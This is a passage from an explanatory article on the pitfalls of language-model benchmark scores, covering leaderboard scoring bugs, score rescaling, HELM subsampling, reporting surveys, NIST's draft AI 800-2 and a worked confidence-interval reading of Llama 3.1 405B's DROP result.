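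Cutting the saved outputs at the first line break instead made DROP scores agree well with the models' other scores, but it could not restore decimals the software had already cut off. Hugging Face estimated that it would have to re-run more than half of the questions, and removed DROP about three weeks after adding it. The faulty code had closely followed DROP's official scoring program, so a developer using the official method could still have got a meaningless score.

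Hugging Face's scores for Meta's first LLaMA models on MMLU, an exam with 57 subjects, differed from the scores in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* attributes the gap to different versions of the test code.

Scores may also differ because of a simple change of scale. In a forum post, *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*, a user got 18.61 for Llama 2 7B on MMLU-Pro, while the leaderboard showed 9.57. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, so guessing gets 10%. Rescaling the result so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect score stays at 100 gives

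(18.61 − 10) / (100 − 10) = 9.57%

So the user and the leaderboard had the same result. On a four-option test like RACE, the same adjustment would turn Llama 3 405B's 58.1% into 44.1%. The user's score on another benchmark, IFEval, also differed from the leaderboard's, and rescaling doesn't explain that gap.

### Subsampling on HELM

HELM, the Stanford project behind *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, uses only part of large test sets to save computing time. HELM's *Reproducing Leaderboards* lists a limit of 1,000 questions per scenario (a task with its dataset) for the original leaderboard and a smaller one called Lite, 10,000 for the MMLU leaderboard, and 100 for the ToRR leaderboard. Before version 0.2.4, the original leaderboard also repeated each test with three different sets of solved examples. From that version on, it used only one set.

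NarrativeQA, which is part of Lite, has 10,557 test questions. If all questions are independent, using only 1,000 of them widens the interval for a score of 80% from ±0.8 to ±2.5 points. The actual loss of precision is smaller, because a random sample of 1,000 has only about three questions per story instead of 30, which reduces the effect of correlation within stories. At a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size falls from about 2,700 to 850, so the interval becomes 1.8 times as wide instead of 3.2 times.

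HELM's instructions make it easy to get the number of questions wrong, because the sample commands store the limit under one name and the settings for some leaderboards store it under another. A researcher who pasted the ToRR settings into the sample commands would run the test with up to 1,000 questions instead of 100.

The name "NQ-Open" can refer to two different versions of Natural Questions. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) lists "NQ-Open" and "NQ-Closed" among the scenarios in HELM Lite. In HELM, the "open" version is open-book, meaning that the model receives text from the Wikipedia page. In research on open-domain question answering, NQ-Open is the version without the page.

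Results can also differ between versions of a leaderboard. *HELM Arabic* (2025), from CRFM, the Stanford centre that runs HELM, was updated in June 2026 with a note that a bug had affected the first version of its results. That month HELM stopped adding evaluations to its leaderboards, according to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*, so the leaderboards can no longer provide scores for new models under common settings.

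Independent leaderboards are useful because developers choose their own settings. 4o4 AI, an AI news website, reports that Stanford built a HELM leaderboard for long inputs partly because developers had tested their models on different versions of the same benchmarks.

### Surveys of reporting

Card and colleagues examined 57 claims of a new best result, drawn from a set of 119 comparisons. They counted a claim only if the paper printed the result in bold and described it as a new best.

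Card and colleagues also examined 97 experiments in which people judged systems' output, all from a 2019 conference. Only 24% reported any significance test, whereas 63% marked the best result in bold or with a star. Among the experiments that used rating scales, 34% omitted the number of ratings per item, and in 7% they could not determine how many items the raters had judged. A reader can't calculate even a simple confidence interval without the number of items.

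In a more recent review, Dhar and colleagues sorted 257 papers about evaluation methods into 22 kinds of concern. Only 24 papers, or 9%, dealt with reporting. Reproducibility was the concern in 1.7% of the papers published up to 2021 and 15.0% of those from 2022 to 2024. Over the same period, papers on the reliability of statistical tests, or on choices such as sample size and significance threshold, disappeared from the collection.

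The review suggests that these questions had become less visible at the main conferences, but it doesn't show that researchers had stopped working on statistics. Miller's paper, for example, came out in November 2024 and isn't counted, probably because the review drew on conference and journal collections.

Dhar and colleagues also compared the 22 concerns with the author checklists for papers submitted to two major groups of conferences. The checklist of the ACL, the main association for language-processing research, covers eight of them. The one for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, covers six. Both include questions about data splits and statistical uncertainty, which would address several of the problems with reading-comprehension scores. Neither covers whether the reference answers are correct or how authors use leaderboards. A checklist also can't guarantee that authors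 follow it.

### NIST's draft guidance

In January 2026, NIST published a first draft of AI 800-2, a voluntary guide to testing language models and AI agents on automated benchmarks. NIST invited comments until 31 March in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft is meant mainly for technical staff who test AI systems, but also for people who use the results when buying or deploying those systems. It has three groups of practices: setting an evaluation's goals and choosing benchmarks to suit them, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

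Putting goals first matters for reading comprehension because a company searching its own archive needs a different text setting from one that wants answers about a single supplied page. NIST's later report AI 800-3 is more specific about statistics and recommends that evaluators state whether they mean benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy.

NIST describes the practices in AI 800-2 as preliminary. In its request for comments, it asked which of them are established and which are emerging.

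### Reading one published score

Meta's model card gives the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B an F1 score of 84.8 on DROP, with three solved examples in the prompt. The Llama 3 report gives the same score for this model. The score does not apply to the post-trained version that people chat with.

Meta's evaluation notes show that it took its DROP questions from the development set, which has 9,536. The usual formula for sampling error gives a margin of ±0.7 points for a score on that many questions. Partial credit could make the true margin slightly smaller.

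**Clustering.** If Llama's mistakes cluster by passage as strongly as those of Anthropic's models, the interval is about ±2.2 points, or 82.6% to 87.0%.

The development questions and answers are public, so the model may have trained on some of them. A confidence interval, however precise, would not account for this. Meta searched its training text for eight-token sequences from its benchmarks, but its method gave no usable estimate of the overlap for DROP.

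Meta's notes don't describe the DROP prompt in full, but the standard task supplies a passage of about 200 words with each question. The score therefore doesn't measure how well the model finds passages or reads long documents.

Meta lists scores on DROP of 84.8% ± 0.7 for Llama and 82.4% ± 0.8 for Google's Gemini Ultra, and these intervals don't overlap. Meta could not run its own tests on models comparable to its 405B model, and Gemini's score comes from prompts with a varying number of examples. With clustering included and the two scores treated as independent, Llama's lead of 2.4 points has an interval of −0.8 to +5.6, which includes zero. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, because the same passages were hard for both models, the interval would be about +0.1 to +4.7.

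The score is evidence that the pretrained model earns roughly 83% to 87% F1 on short passages and questions like DROP's, assuming it had not learned the answers in training. The model may also be better than Gemini Ultra on such questions, but determining that would require both models' answers to the same questions under the same prompt.
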